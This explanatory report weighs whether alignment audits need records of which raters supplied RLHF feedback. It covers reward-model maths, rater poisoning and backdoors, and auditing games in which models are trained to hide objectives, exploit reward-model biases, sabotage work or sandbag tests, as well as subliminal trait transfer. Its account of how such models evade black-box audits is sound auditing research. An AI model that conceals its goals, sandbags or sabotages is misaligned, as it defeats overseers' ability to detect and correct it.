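# Records of who supplied human feedback, and whether auditing AI alignment requires them

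## How human feedback enters a model, and what a record of its source contains

Human feedback is the part of a language model's training in which people supply the standard for a good answer. A language model generates text by predicting which words are likely to follow an input, called the prompt. In the first phase of training, pre-training, it learns to continue text from very large collections of human writing, but it is not yet an assistant. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 completed a half-sentence about the president of the United States in 2006 with the name George W. Bush and then a string of unrelated calendar facts. Such a model also tends to reproduce the harmful and biased speech in its data (Coyne, 2026, *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*). To correct these problems in a second phase, developers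 pay people to write example answers, choose between answers and draw up scoring criteria, and they adjust the model until its output fits those judgments.

The best-known method for this second phase is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers train a separate model on people's choices between answers, then train the language model to produce answers that the separate model scores highly. In this report, "raters" means the people who supply the feedback, who are also called annotators, labelers, or AI trainers.

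A developer who says that a model trained on human feedback is aligned, meaning that it behaves as its makers intend, relies in part on the judgment of raters whom hardly anyone outside the company and its contractors could identify. People disagree about whether this matters. Some hold that an auditor cannot check the claim without records of who supplied the feedback. Others hold that the data and a log of how the developer used them are enough. A third view treats the identity of raters as a question of labour ethics, including pay, credit and working conditions, rather than model safety. The debate rarely goes by a single name. This section first describes what happens to one piece of feedback and what someone could record about it.

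### The path of one preference label

Suppose a user sends a chatbot a poem for a sister's wedding and asks whether it is any good. The developer's current model writes two answers. In answer A, it calls the poem wonderful. In answer B, it praises the opening and says the last verse needs work. A rater reads both, consults the written guidelines and picks A, and that choice is recorded as a preference label.

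The standard account of what happens next comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT model. Lambert treats the model's three training stages as the canonical recipe, although large developers now use many more. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data vendor. To speed up the work, each rater ranked between four and nine answers to a prompt at once. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so a single task yielded between 6 and 36 preference labels. Raters agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time, and most comparisons had only one rater because of cost.

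When several raters judge the same pair of answers, the developer has to combine their verdicts, for instance by majority vote. Information about the source can first be lost at this step, since a majority label doesn't show who dissented. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, write a training item as a prompt, two answers and one binary digit for the rater's choice, with nothing that refers to a particular rater.

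The items then train a reward model, usually a language model with an altered last layer, so that it outputs a single number, r, for a prompt and an answer. The number has no natural unit. It gets its meaning from a formula for paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every item a hidden strength p greater than zero and sets the chance that item i beats item j at p(i) / (p(i) + p(j)). If each strength is written as e^r, this simplifies to

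P(chosen beats rejected) = σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ, the sigmoid, turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training looks for the scores that make the following loss as small as possible on average over all items:

loss = −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) )

The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the rater's choice. If both answers to the poem have the same score, the probability is one half and the penalty is about 0.69. If A, the rater's choice, scores 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the penalty is 0.13. If A scores 2 points lower, the probability falls to 0.12 and the penalty rises to 2.13.

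The correction to the gap between the two scores follows the same pattern. Its size equals the probability that the reward model gave to the answer the rater rejected, so it is about seven times as large when A is 2 points behind as when A is 2 points ahead. A label that contradicts what the reward model has learned so far therefore changes the scores more than a label that agrees with it. The formula applies the same correction whether the rater behind the odd label was careless, dishonest, or the only one who read the poem properly.

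In the last stage, the language model writes answers to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the language model towards the kinds of answer that scored well. A penalty for drifting from the starting model limits how far training can exploit errors in the scores. For InstructGPT, rankings on 33,000 prompts trained the reward model, and the reinforcement learning used 31,000 prompts without human labels. A rater who preferred the flattering answer may never have seen those 31,000 prompts, and that choice affected the final model only through its small effect on a reward model with six billion parameters. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, shorten the path from the rater's choice to the language model by leaving out the reward model and training directly on the labels.

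### Demonstrations and rubrics

A demonstration is an example answer that a person writes for the model to imitate, and it is used before any of the steps above. OpenAI trained the first version of InstructGPT on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. That version and similar ones then generated most of the answers that raters compared, so the people who write demonstrations also influence which answers later raters can choose from.

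Lambert judges that text from stronger models has largely replaced human-written example answers in training, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems, whereas leading developers still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Models supply preference labels too. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model picks the better of two answers according to a written principle. The source of this feedback is a model version, a prompt, and whoever wrote the principle. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but not very biased, and that model labels are the reverse. If that is right, failing to record which model labelled a batch could do more harm than failing to record which person did, because the same error will run through the whole batch.

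A rubric is a written list of criteria by which a person or a model scores answers. Lambert prints one for a prompt in which a museum curator asks for five obscure artefacts. One of its hard rules is that the answer includes exactly five; one of its looser principles asks for informative and engaging language. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the general form. A judge, commonly another model, scores the answer on each criterion, and the reward is the weighted sum of those scores:

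reward = w(1)·s(1) + w(2)·s(2) + … + w(K)·s(K)

Here s(k) is the score on criterion k and w(k) is its weight. Whoever writes the rubric sets the criteria and often the weights, and can do so without reading any answers.

We can estimate this leverage from a small case. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a training run on 402 prompts with expert-curated criteria, an average of 7.44 per prompt. Four-fifths of the prompts were used for training. The model wrote eight answers to each, and another model scored them. One pass through the training prompts would therefore produce about 2,570 answers and 19,000 verdicts on single criteria. The person who wrote one prompt's rubric influences the reward for eight answers on every pass. A principle that applies to all prompts, as in the fixed-constitution methods that Shan and Shao describe, would influence the reward for all 2,570, while the rater who compared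 two answers about a poem decided one pair.

Models write some rubrics. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used stronger language models to generate rubrics from reference answers that stood in for expert supervision. Lambert reproduces a prompt for this kind of task that specifies 7 to 20 criteria per question, with weights from 1 to 5 and negative weights for common mistakes. A person who edits that prompt can change every rubric generated with it.

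The comparison with a single label slightly understates raters' influence. A preference label affects every score that the reward model later gives, though only as one item among very many. Raters also usually give more than one label. If InstructGPT's 33,000 ranking tasks had been divided evenly among its 40 or so raters, each would have done about 825, or 2.5 per cent of the total. Someone reading the labels one at a time could not see that share.

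### Three layers of record

A developer could keep three layers of records about the wedding poem. A signal record shows which dataset, reward or rubric version was used in which training run, and names no people. A rater record links each item of feedback to one rater, usually by a pseudonymous ID. An identity record links that ID to a verified person and is stored separately. The following entry is invented.

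| Field | Entry | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Item | P-20731: wedding poem, answers A and B, A preferred | Signal |
| Date | 12 March 2026 | Signal |
| Guideline version | Helpfulness guidelines 4.2 | Signal |
| Model that wrote the answers | Assistant checkpoint 17 | Signal |
| Training runs that used the item | Reward model 9; reinforcement-learning runs 31 and 33 | Signal |
| Vendor | Vendor K, batch 3 | Signal or rater |
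| Rater ID | R-5093 | Rater |
| Reviewer | R-0417, approved | Rater |
| Person behind R-5093 | Legal name, proof of identity and contract, in Vendor K's files | Identity |

Suppose that after run 33 the model starts to praise whatever users show it. The developer can see from the signal record that run 33 used reward model 9, which items trained that reward model, and which guidelines applied. If version 4.2 of the guidelines told raters to reward encouragement, rater R-5093 did the job well and the fault lies in the instructions. With the rater record, the developer can collect everything R-5093 labelled and check whether this rater picks the flattering answer more often than others who worked from the same guidelines. The developer would need the identity record to establish that R-5093 and R-6120 are one person with two accounts, or that the person who passed the screening test has handed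 the work to somebody else.

The vendor's name could go in either of the first two layers, since it identifies a company and not a person. A developer should have it without special effort. In Lambert's account, the buyer and vendor agree on detailed instructions, and the vendor then delivers weekly batches, typically for six weeks; the buyer can expect to discard more of the early batches than of the late ones. The developer is less likely to receive the link between an item and its rater, because the vendor may hold it and may have no duty to share it.

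An entry for a rubric would contain the author's ID instead of the rater's. If a model wrote the rubric, the entry needs the model version, the prompt used to generate the rubric, and the person responsible for that prompt.

Public records of human feedback don't always link raters to their labels. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* names raters in its acknowledgements but doesn't connect any of them to a label. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) reports that a single rater chose the prompt and ranked the two answers for each entry in Anthropic's public preference dataset, but that the entry contains only the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected one. An auditor couldn't use either source to gather all the labels from one person.

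### Keeping, inspecting and publishing

People who call for transparency about raters may want developers to keep records, auditors to be able to inspect them, or the public to be able to read them. They often move from one of these demands to another without distinguishing them.

Whoever collects the labels must record which rater gave each one at the time, because that link can't be recovered later from the labels alone. Keeping these records takes storage and some discipline, and they need protection because they show what named or identifiable people thought about sensitive prompts. Inspecting them requires a second party with a right of access and terms for using it. An auditor might work with pseudonymous IDs on the developer's own machines, draw a sample, and ask the vendor to confirm a few identities without learning the rest.

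Publishing records of who supplied feedback raises stronger objections than keeping them or showing them to an auditor. Publication could expose raters to harassment, or to offers from people who want to influence a model. Lambert reports that default contract terms often prohibit open release of the data, and a developer that sees its preference data as an advantage will not want to give them away. These objections don't apply to keeping a record, and confidentiality terms could address most of them when an auditor inspects one. A developer could publish its guidelines, show its rater records to an auditor and leave the raters' identities with the vendor.

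An alignment audit is a structured examination of whether a model has tendencies that its developer did not intend or did not disclose, and whether the evidence supports the developer's claims about its behaviour. A capability test measures how well a model performs a task, but a model can do well on every task and still flatter its users or contain a backdoor, a trained-in behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The developer's own staff may conduct an audit, or the developer may invite an outside firm, a non-profit or a university group to do so. A public body may also conduct one, by agreement or under legal powers. An internal team can usually query the training database directly. Outsiders depend on the access they obtain, which may stop at the finished model's answers or extend to its weights, its training data and the records behind them. Lambert lists as an open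 problem that the closed nature of industrial RLHF prevents checking whether a model's behaviour matches the instructions its raters received.

### What the disagreement turns on

The views part over what an auditor loses when the rater record is missing, and the answer may differ with the job in hand.

One of an auditor's jobs is to trace a behaviour, such as flattering users, to the feedback responsible. Influence functions estimate how a model's behaviour would change if one training item counted for slightly more or less. An auditor can use them to find items, then read and judge those items without knowing who labelled them. If that is enough to find the cause, the rater ID is a convenience. It looks more important if the cause is one person's habit, spread thinly over 800 rankings, none of which is clearly wrong on its own.

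Another reason to record who supplied feedback is to catch data poisoning, the deliberate supply of training data meant to give the model a behaviour its developer does not want. Rando and Tramèr assume a rater who puts a secret word into prompts and then marks the harmful answer as the better one. The dispute is over how much of the feedback one person would have to control, and whether a list of everything that person labelled would reveal the sabotage.

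To judge how far an alignment claim rests on the quality of the raters, an auditor has to know what the raters were for. Coyne distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide, in which case a good rater decides as the designers would. They may instead provide evidence, either about a matter of fact, where expertise counts, or about what a community finds offensive. Or they may have some authority as representatives of the wider population, in which case the make-up of the group matters more than anyone's skill. An auditor can test whether raters agree with the designers by comparing their labels with a reference set, without learning who the raters were. To test whether a group was representative, the auditor has to know something about who was in it, but a table of ages, languages and countries might be enough, without names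 or links to individual labels.

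## The view that an alignment audit needs to know who supplied the feedback

A developer who says that human feedback aligned its model is making a claim about the model and a claim about how people trained it. The case for rater records starts from the second claim. Supporters rarely set out the full argument, so the version below is a reconstruction from work on auditing, data security and the weaknesses of RLHF.

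1. The claim that human feedback aligned a model is partly a claim about a process: suitable people judged the answers, and their judgments steered the training.
2. Tests of the finished model sample only some of its behaviours, so good test results cannot replace evidence about the process.
3. Some faults in the process belong to a source of feedback and not to any single item, so an auditor who reads items one at a time will miss them.
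4. Therefore an auditor without records of the sources cannot check part of the claim.

Suppose a developer advertises that physicians rated its model's medical answers. An auditor could ask the model a thousand medical questions and find the answers good without learning whether a physician had ever rated one. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), which proposes cryptographic proofs of how a model was trained, argues more generally that verification of training is "hollow" without credible claims about the data used. A patient who cares only about the answers would not need to know who rated them if tests could show that the answers are good in every case.

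An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs to a system and read its outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) explains that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about such a system without further assumptions. If a backdoor responds to one prompt in a million, an auditor who tries 10,000 random prompts has about a 99 per cent chance of missing it. An auditor can miss the effects of bad feedback in the same way. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) describes work by Entezami and colleagues on an attacker who controls the platform that collects preference labels and corrupts only those on a chosen topic. The model went wrong on that topic but still seemed satisfactory on others.

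### Faults that belong to a source

The argument depends mostly on the claim about sources, which a small calculation can illustrate. An even share of InstructGPT's 33,000 ranking tasks was about 825 per rater. Suppose each task is one choice between a longer and a shorter answer, and raters in general pick the longer one half the time. A rater who picks it 60 per cent of the time would pick it about 82 times more than expected over 825 tasks. Chance alone would typically produce a deviation of about 14, so an auditor who can group the labels by rater will see the habit clearly. Across all 33,000 tasks, the typical chance deviation is about 91, so an excess of 82 would not stand out. Reading the labels wouldn't help either, since the longer answer is often the better one.

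The comparison only works if raters receive similar prompts. Another objection is that a habit too faint to see in the pooled labels may be too faint to change the model. The habit would matter more if this rater had judged most of the prompts on one subject. An auditor could then find the pattern without any IDs by sorting the labels by subject, but couldn't tell whether the subject or the rater caused it.

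AI-generated text provides better evidence that a fault can belong to a source. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report on protecting AI systems from tampering, discuss subliminal learning, in which a model with some trait writes text unrelated to that trait, and a second model trained on the text acquires the trait. An auditor could read every item and find nothing wrong, so Banerjee and Aarne want developers to record which model generated each synthetic sample. The effect occurs only when both models derive from the same base model, so it supports keeping source records for AI feedback but provides little evidence about human raters.

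Researchers sort human feedback by rater for their own purposes. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a project on teaching AI agents to handle private information, asked raters to explain their choices. A model checked each explanation against the rater's preference and the boxes the rater had ticked. The researchers then manually reviewed the raters whose explanations were poor and removed some of them. This required knowing which explanations came from the same person.

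### What supporters ask developers to disclose

The works that an advocate of rater records would most naturally cite ask for less than the argument needs.

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) ends its survey of RLHF's weaknesses with a list of details that companies should disclose to auditors, the public or both. It says companies should explain how they selected and trained raters, because raters might be "malicious, unrepresentative, or incapable". They should also describe how they chose the examples for rating, what type of feedback they collected, how they checked its quality and the consistency between raters, and whether the reward model treated disagreement as noise. If the examples came from a public application, companies should also say what they did to prevent poisoning.

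These details describe the workforce and the procedure. None of them links a label to a rater, although the survey warns that a single rater could plant a backdoor. OpenAI had reported that about half its raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi, that about half were aged 25 to 34, and that it selected raters for agreement with its researchers. The survey mentions this selection when it discusses findings that ChatGPT models became more politically biased after RLHF, but adds that the exact cause remains unclear. To test whether selection was the cause, a researcher would have to compare the labels of different groups of raters. Totals for the whole workforce don't allow that comparison, but a group code on each label would, even without individual IDs.

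In their 2024 paper, Casper and colleagues argue for "outside-the-box" access, which means access to information about how a system was developed and deployed, such as code, documentation, training data and internal test results. They expect it to help auditors design tests, notice likely problems and trace problems to their sources, by which they mean datasets and developers' decisions. They point to audits of widely used datasets that found hateful and child-abuse material others had overlooked. They come closest to discussing raters when they note that, if an unrepresentative group of people supplied the training data, an auditor would know which social biases to look for. The auditor would need a description of the group to do this, but the proposal does not extend beyond data and methods.

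Security agencies give more detailed advice on record-keeping. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote *AI Data Security* (2025) with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is mainly for organisations that use AI in their operations, including defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure. The agencies recommend tracking where data came from and what happened to it in a cryptographically signed, append-only ledger. They also say organisations should use digital signatures to authenticate datasets for RLHF, and anyone who later revises the data should sign the revision.

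A signed revision identifies whoever edited the dataset, not the rater who supplied the original label. If a rater gives a dishonest label at the outset, the signature on the dataset would only confirm that nobody had altered that label since. The NSA guidance therefore also covers only datasets, not raters.

Banerjee and Aarne look further back in the supply chain, to the vendor. They want developers to treat purchased data with extra suspicion and call for research into custody records that data providers could show their customers. The clearest demand for rater records is in *The Feedback Provenance Gap*, a post on a personal engineering blog. It recommends that every item of feedback be stored with the rater's identity, the guideline version, the date and the level of agreement between raters at the time, and that this information stay with the item through training. The post contains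 no measurements and mostly concerns undocumented filtering and reweighting after collection, which a signal record would cover.

### Chain of custody and batch recall

The same post calls the record of feedback a chain of custody. In a criminal case, everyone who handles a blood sample signs for it, so a court can tell whether the sample in the laboratory is the one from the scene. A preference label similarly passes from the rater to the vendor, then through the developer's filters and into a training run.

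Engineers have already designed or built much of the later part of this chain. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes signed statements that list the datasets, versions and sampling rules behind a model and apply only to that exact model file. In *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), the developers recorded five stages, from the first training run to the final benchmark tests, and stored each record beside the files it describes. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a way to check that a training run used a given piece of data, or that it did not. In all three, the chain begins after someone has assembled the data.

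Extending it back to the rater would help against an attack like the one Entezami and colleagues considered, in which the platform can reverse a label after an honest rater has given it. An ID alone would do harm, because it would lead the auditor to an innocent person. The rater would have to sign the label or keep a copy of it.

The comparison fails in two ways. Custody protects an item from being swapped or altered, but it can't show that the person at the start of the chain was honest or competent. An auditor also can't examine a label in the model the way a second laboratory can retest the blood sample, because the label doesn't remain there as a separate object. The ledger in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) lists the documents used at each training step, and changing one entry would invalidate every later one. Its checks show that the record is intact, but not that the developer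 carried out the training correctly.

A developer can use rater IDs to list everything that one person labelled, much as a car maker can use batch numbers to find the cars with faulty airbags. A mechanic can then replace the airbags, but the developer can't remove the labels from a trained model. Every item adjusts the same weights, the numbers that determine the model's output, and the size of each adjustment depends on what the model had learned from earlier items. One writer's demonstrations also affect the answers that other people compare, and deleting the demonstrations would not undo that effect.

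The developer's position is more like that of a bakery with contaminated flour. The bakery can't take the flour out of the bread, so it withdraws every loaf made from that dough and keeps the rest of the sack out of the next batch. A signal record is enough to identify the affected models, and the rater record shows which labels to leave out when retraining. Because training is not fully repeatable, the second run may also differ from the first for unrelated reasons. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) concludes from this that the record made during training is the only authoritative account of how a model came about. This makes a clean recall less likely, but it is also a good reason to keep records from the start.

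### From useful to necessary

All this makes source records useful. They would be necessary only if no other evidence could support the auditor's conclusion. The incompleteness of tests doesn't establish that, because it is an equally good reason to give auditors other kinds of deeper access.

Casper and colleagues (2024) give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model adapts its answers to a user's politics. With white-box access, the auditor can inspect the model's internal workings to check whether they distinguish conservative users from liberal ones at all. If they don't, that is stronger evidence against this kind of flattery than any set of test conversations, and it requires no information about raters. Access to the data may also provide stronger evidence than test conversations without that information. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports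 that black-box methods rarely detected loyalties planted in models, while monitoring the dataset reliably identified the poisoned samples.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit but does not settle when an auditor needs more. That depends on what the auditor wants to conclude.

| Conclusion | Least evidence that would support it |
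|---|---|
| The model flatters users less than its predecessor did | Tests of both models |
| About nine labels in ten follow the guidelines | A random sample of labels, the guidelines and new raters to check them |
| Run 33 used the dataset that the developer named | Signal record |
| No rater supplied more than 5 per cent of the labels | Rater record |
| The developer kept dismissed raters' labels out of training | Rater record and signal record |
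| A pattern in the labels came from one rater and not from the guidelines | Rater record |
| Forty IDs belong to forty different people | Identity record |
| Physicians rated the medical answers | Rater record and identity record |

So the argument shows that auditors need to know who supplied the feedback when they draw conclusions about how the labels were divided among raters, whether a fault came from one of them, or who the raters were. It doesn't show this for conclusions about how the model behaves or how accurate the labels are on average.

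A developer could offer its own summary in place of the records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a stricter standard, under which auditors independently verify what companies claim. Auditors would then sometimes need rater records to check the disclosures that Casper and colleagues requested in 2023, because they can't recalculate each rater's consistency from a summary. But according to the same paper, most evaluators had only the access that ordinary users have as of December 2025. The paper also warns that auditors easily end up examining what is most legible instead of what matters most for risk, and a tidy list of rater IDs could lead them to do that.

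The records also would not be enough to support every conclusion in the table. An ID identifies an account, and the person behind it may have passed the work to a chatbot, a practice that Casper and colleagues described in 2023 as increasingly common among knowledge workers. A developer can also avoid the demand for these records by reporting only how the model performed on tests and saying nothing about who judged the answers, because an auditor then has no claim about raters to check.

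## The view that the data and the model tell an auditor enough

If a clerk mixed up two files and the label on the wedding poem ended up under another rater's ID, the trained model would be exactly the same, because the loss formula doesn't include who made the choice. People who think auditors can do without rater records can argue from this that a bad label does its harm through its content, whoever gave it, so an auditor should examine the data, the reward and the model. They can add that models now supply much of the feedback, so records about people cover a shrinking part of what steers training. Researchers rarely argue for this view directly. It is reconstructed here from the way they run audits, in which the auditors get a model and sometimes its training data, but no list of raters.

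The mixed-up files show that a rater's identity has no effect of its own on the model, but it might still help an auditor find bad labels. If the poem label is bad, the auditor can use the rater ID to find R-5093's other labels, or search by content to find every label for which the flattering answer won, whoever chose it. If the guidelines had encouraged all 40 raters to reward flattery, the search by ID would find about one in forty of the bad labels, while the search by content could find most of them. But a search by content would miss the rater who picks the longer answer slightly too often. The argument therefore works best for faults that an auditor can see in the data or in the model's behaviour.

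### Audits of planted faults

In an auditing game, researchers plant a fault in a model and keep it secret to test how well auditors can find it. Marks and colleagues described the best-known example in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025). They trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models, meaning the kinds of answer that reward models score too highly. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how the training worked. The model first learned from synthetic documents that attributed 52 biases to reward models. Further training on example answers, followed by reinforcement learning, taught it to act on those biases and to hide its objective. The model in the replication recommended films, urged users to vote and wrote numbers with needless decimal places.

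Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench*, a later benchmark for auditing methods, that three of the four human teams that investigated the original model found the objective. Marks and colleagues found that when the model continued a third-person passage about an AI assistant, 11.4 per cent of samples revealed something about reward-model biases. They also examined the model with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret.

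In July 2025, Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that an AI agent playing the same game with chat, interpretability and data-analysis tools found the objective in 13 per cent of attempts. The rate rose to 42 per cent when the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings. The most useful tools were those for interpretability and for searching the training data by meaning. The researchers had used this game to develop the agent, so its success rate may be unrepresentative.

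None of the winning teams needed to know who had rated anything. But Marks and colleagues had planted the fault through data, and no rater had caused it, so a record of raters would have contained nothing useful. The data were also unusually revealing, because the documents described the biases in plain prose and an auditor could find them by searching for text about reward models. A rater's preference for flattery would be harder to find, because the data would show only a series of ordinary choices with no explanation.

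Sheshadri and colleagues tested this difference in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours in models, such as flattery and a secret loyalty to Russia's interests. For each behaviour, they trained one version of a model on 40,000 documents that described it and another on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They then trained each version not to confess, once with a milder method and once with a stronger one, which produced 56 models. An AI agent questioned each model and made ten guesses at its behaviour, and succeeded if one was right.

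The agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of attempts on models trained on documents and given the milder concealment training, but in only 22.2 per cent on models trained on conversations and given the stronger version. For this harder group, no tool improved on ordinary questioning by more than 2.1 percentage points. Preference labels resemble the conversations more than the documents, because they show which behaviour the developer rewarded without describing it. Faults from raters are therefore likely to be harder to find than the fault in the original game.

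The agent in *AuditBench* had no access to the training data, so the results concern inspection of the model alone. Ordinary questioning succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts across all the models. The best tool, which used a second model to write varied openings for the target to complete, raised this to 58.0 per cent. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity did worse than that. One of them, meant to make models more honest, often led them to admit to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads. In its 2026 CHIVE project, Anthropic similarly found that agents with tools for reading internal activity predicted the effects of prompt changes no better than agents that only read the transcript.

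Some of these failures come from the auditor. The *AuditBench* agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and it never used a simpler text-completion tool in two-thirds of the attempts in which it had one. A stronger auditor might do much better with the same access. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, but its reports and average scores exposed only one saboteur. A human auditor who read the most suspicious of these conversations classified all five models correctly within two hours. This was an easier test because the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal themselves. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, by Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), describes a harder one on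 sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during tests. It reports that auditors who did not know the models' training history classified one of five correctly, and two of five once they could train the models themselves.

These failures show that access to the model is often not enough, but they don't show that rater records would have helped, since no rater caused any of the faults. Another result from the replication suggests that some behaviours can't be traced to any rater. Sheshadri and colleagues held back five biases and removed every preference pair in which one of them applied. The trained model exploited those biases anyway, apparently because it had learned the general aim of pleasing reward models. An auditor could have found the source in the documents, but not by looking for a rater who had rewarded the behaviour.

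### Feedback from models

The rest of the case concerns how much of the feedback still comes from people. In Constitutional AI, a model first criticises its own answers against the written principles and rewrites them, and the developer trains it on the new versions. The model then chooses between answers. In the original version, which Anthropic published in 2022, the model judged only which answer was less harmful, and people still supplied the labels for helpfulness.

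Model judges that apply rubrics cost far less than people would for the same work. *Autorubric* reports a judging cost of about $12 for its whole training run. Over 50 steps of 32 prompts each, the judge gave about 95,000 verdicts on single criteria, or nearly 8,000 per dollar.

The share of feedback that models supply is harder to establish. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) write in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* that developers are increasingly replacing human preference labels with evaluations by models. Treutlein and colleagues state that Anthropic uses existing Claude models to generate training data for later ones. These sources make it plausible that people supply a shrinking share of the feedback, but neither gives a percentage.

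People can also supply a smaller share of the labels without losing influence. They still write constitutions and many rubrics, and they supply the labels that developers use to check model judges. *Rubrics as Rewards* found that scores matched human preferences better when models wrote the rubrics with the help of reference answers than without them. Someone has to supply or approve those answers.

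Xia and colleagues propose a method that makes the influence of the remaining raters easy to calculate. Model judges have systematic biases, such as a preference for longer answers or for whichever answer comes first, and simply adding a few human labels to the pile does not generally correct them. In the proposed method, the judge also labels the pairs that people have labelled. The developer can then estimate how far the judge's bias distorts the training loss, and subtract the distortion:

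corrected loss = (average loss on model-labelled pairs) − (average of w × [loss with the judge's label − loss with the rater's label] on human-labelled pairs)

The weight w adjusts for differences between the two sets of answers. Suppose the model judge labels 100,000 pairs, people label 1,000, and w is always 1. Changing one rater's label then shifts the corrected loss by a thousandth of the difference between the two possible losses for that pair. Changing one of the judge's labels shifts it by a hundred-thousandth. If ten raters shared the human labels equally, each would control a tenth of the correction, although people had supplied less than 1 per cent of the labels. The method also assumes that the human labels are accurate, so any error the raters shared would become part of the standard.

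This is a good answer to the claim that people no longer matter, but a weaker argument for recording who they are, because a smaller body of human work is also easier to inspect. An auditor could ask new raters to judge all 1,000 pairs again, and could read a whole constitution. Rubrics are especially easy to inspect. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that model-written rubrics often contain redundant criteria or reward the wrong kind of answer. A careful reader could notice either fault without knowing who wrote the rubric. Missing criteria are harder to notice, but an auditor could not work out what they are from the author's name.

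An auditor does need to know which model applied the rubric. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained the same small model on medical and scientific questions with five different judges. The trained models' scores varied substantially with the choice of judge alone, and a simple average of the judges' scores did no better than the best single judge. Xia and colleagues note that judges also tend to favour models similar to themselves. To check for this, an auditor must know which model judged the answers and which model wrote them. The model that wrote them also matters because a model in training can bias its own preference data through the answers it offers for comparison, as Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) show in *Alignment Tampering*.

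### Traits that a reader cannot see in the data

The main objection to relying on content is subliminal learning, the transfer of a trait from one model to another through unrelated text. In the original experiment, published in *Nature* in 2026, Cloud and colleagues gave a model a preference for a particular animal and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any explicit reference to the animal and trained a second model on what remained, which acquired the preference too.

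*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises Cloud and colleagues' explanation. A teacher model and a student model start with the same weights. Giving the teacher a preference shifts its weights, which also slightly changes the numbers it writes. When the student learns to imitate those numbers, its weights move in a similar direction and it picks up the preference too. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with different starting weights, which suggested that a shared base model was necessary.

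Researchers now disagree about this condition. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) supports it with an experiment in which a Qwen student learned from numbers written by an OLMo model that preferred dogs. After training, the student chose dogs in 5.2 per cent of its answers, down from 10.1 per cent before. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) calls the effect fragile. It attributes the effect to LoRA, which trains a small add-on instead of all the model's weights, and reports that the effect disappears when the whole model is trained.

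Tang and colleagues found the effect under both conditions that were supposed to rule it out. They trained a whole model without LoRA and still saw transfer. They also varied what the teacher and student had in common, and compared each student with control students trained on an unbiased teacher's numbers. These are some of their results for Pythia and OLMo, two families of open models.

| Teacher and student | Students that exceeded every control | Median gain among those students |
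|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with the same starting weights but a different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

The gains are measured in percentage points of the probability that the student names the chosen animal. A shared base model evidently makes transfer much stronger in this setting, even if it isn't necessary. Most of the detailed experiments used a very small model, with 160 million parameters, and the traits were harmless preferences for animals, trees and colours. Many of the strongest results between different Pythia models also came after training so long that it weakened the student's general language ability. The results therefore show that the effect can cross between models, but not how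 large a risk it poses to a commercial developer.

An auditor might still detect the trait by counting how often each number occurs instead of reading the data. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that occurred at the same frequencies. In Pythia these preserved between 40 and 92 per cent of the transfer, so the frequencies carried part of the signal. In OLMo they preserved only 5 to 36 per cent, so counting would reveal less. To recognise the frequencies as unusual, an auditor would also need to know which model wrote the data and compare them with the output of an unbiased version of that model.

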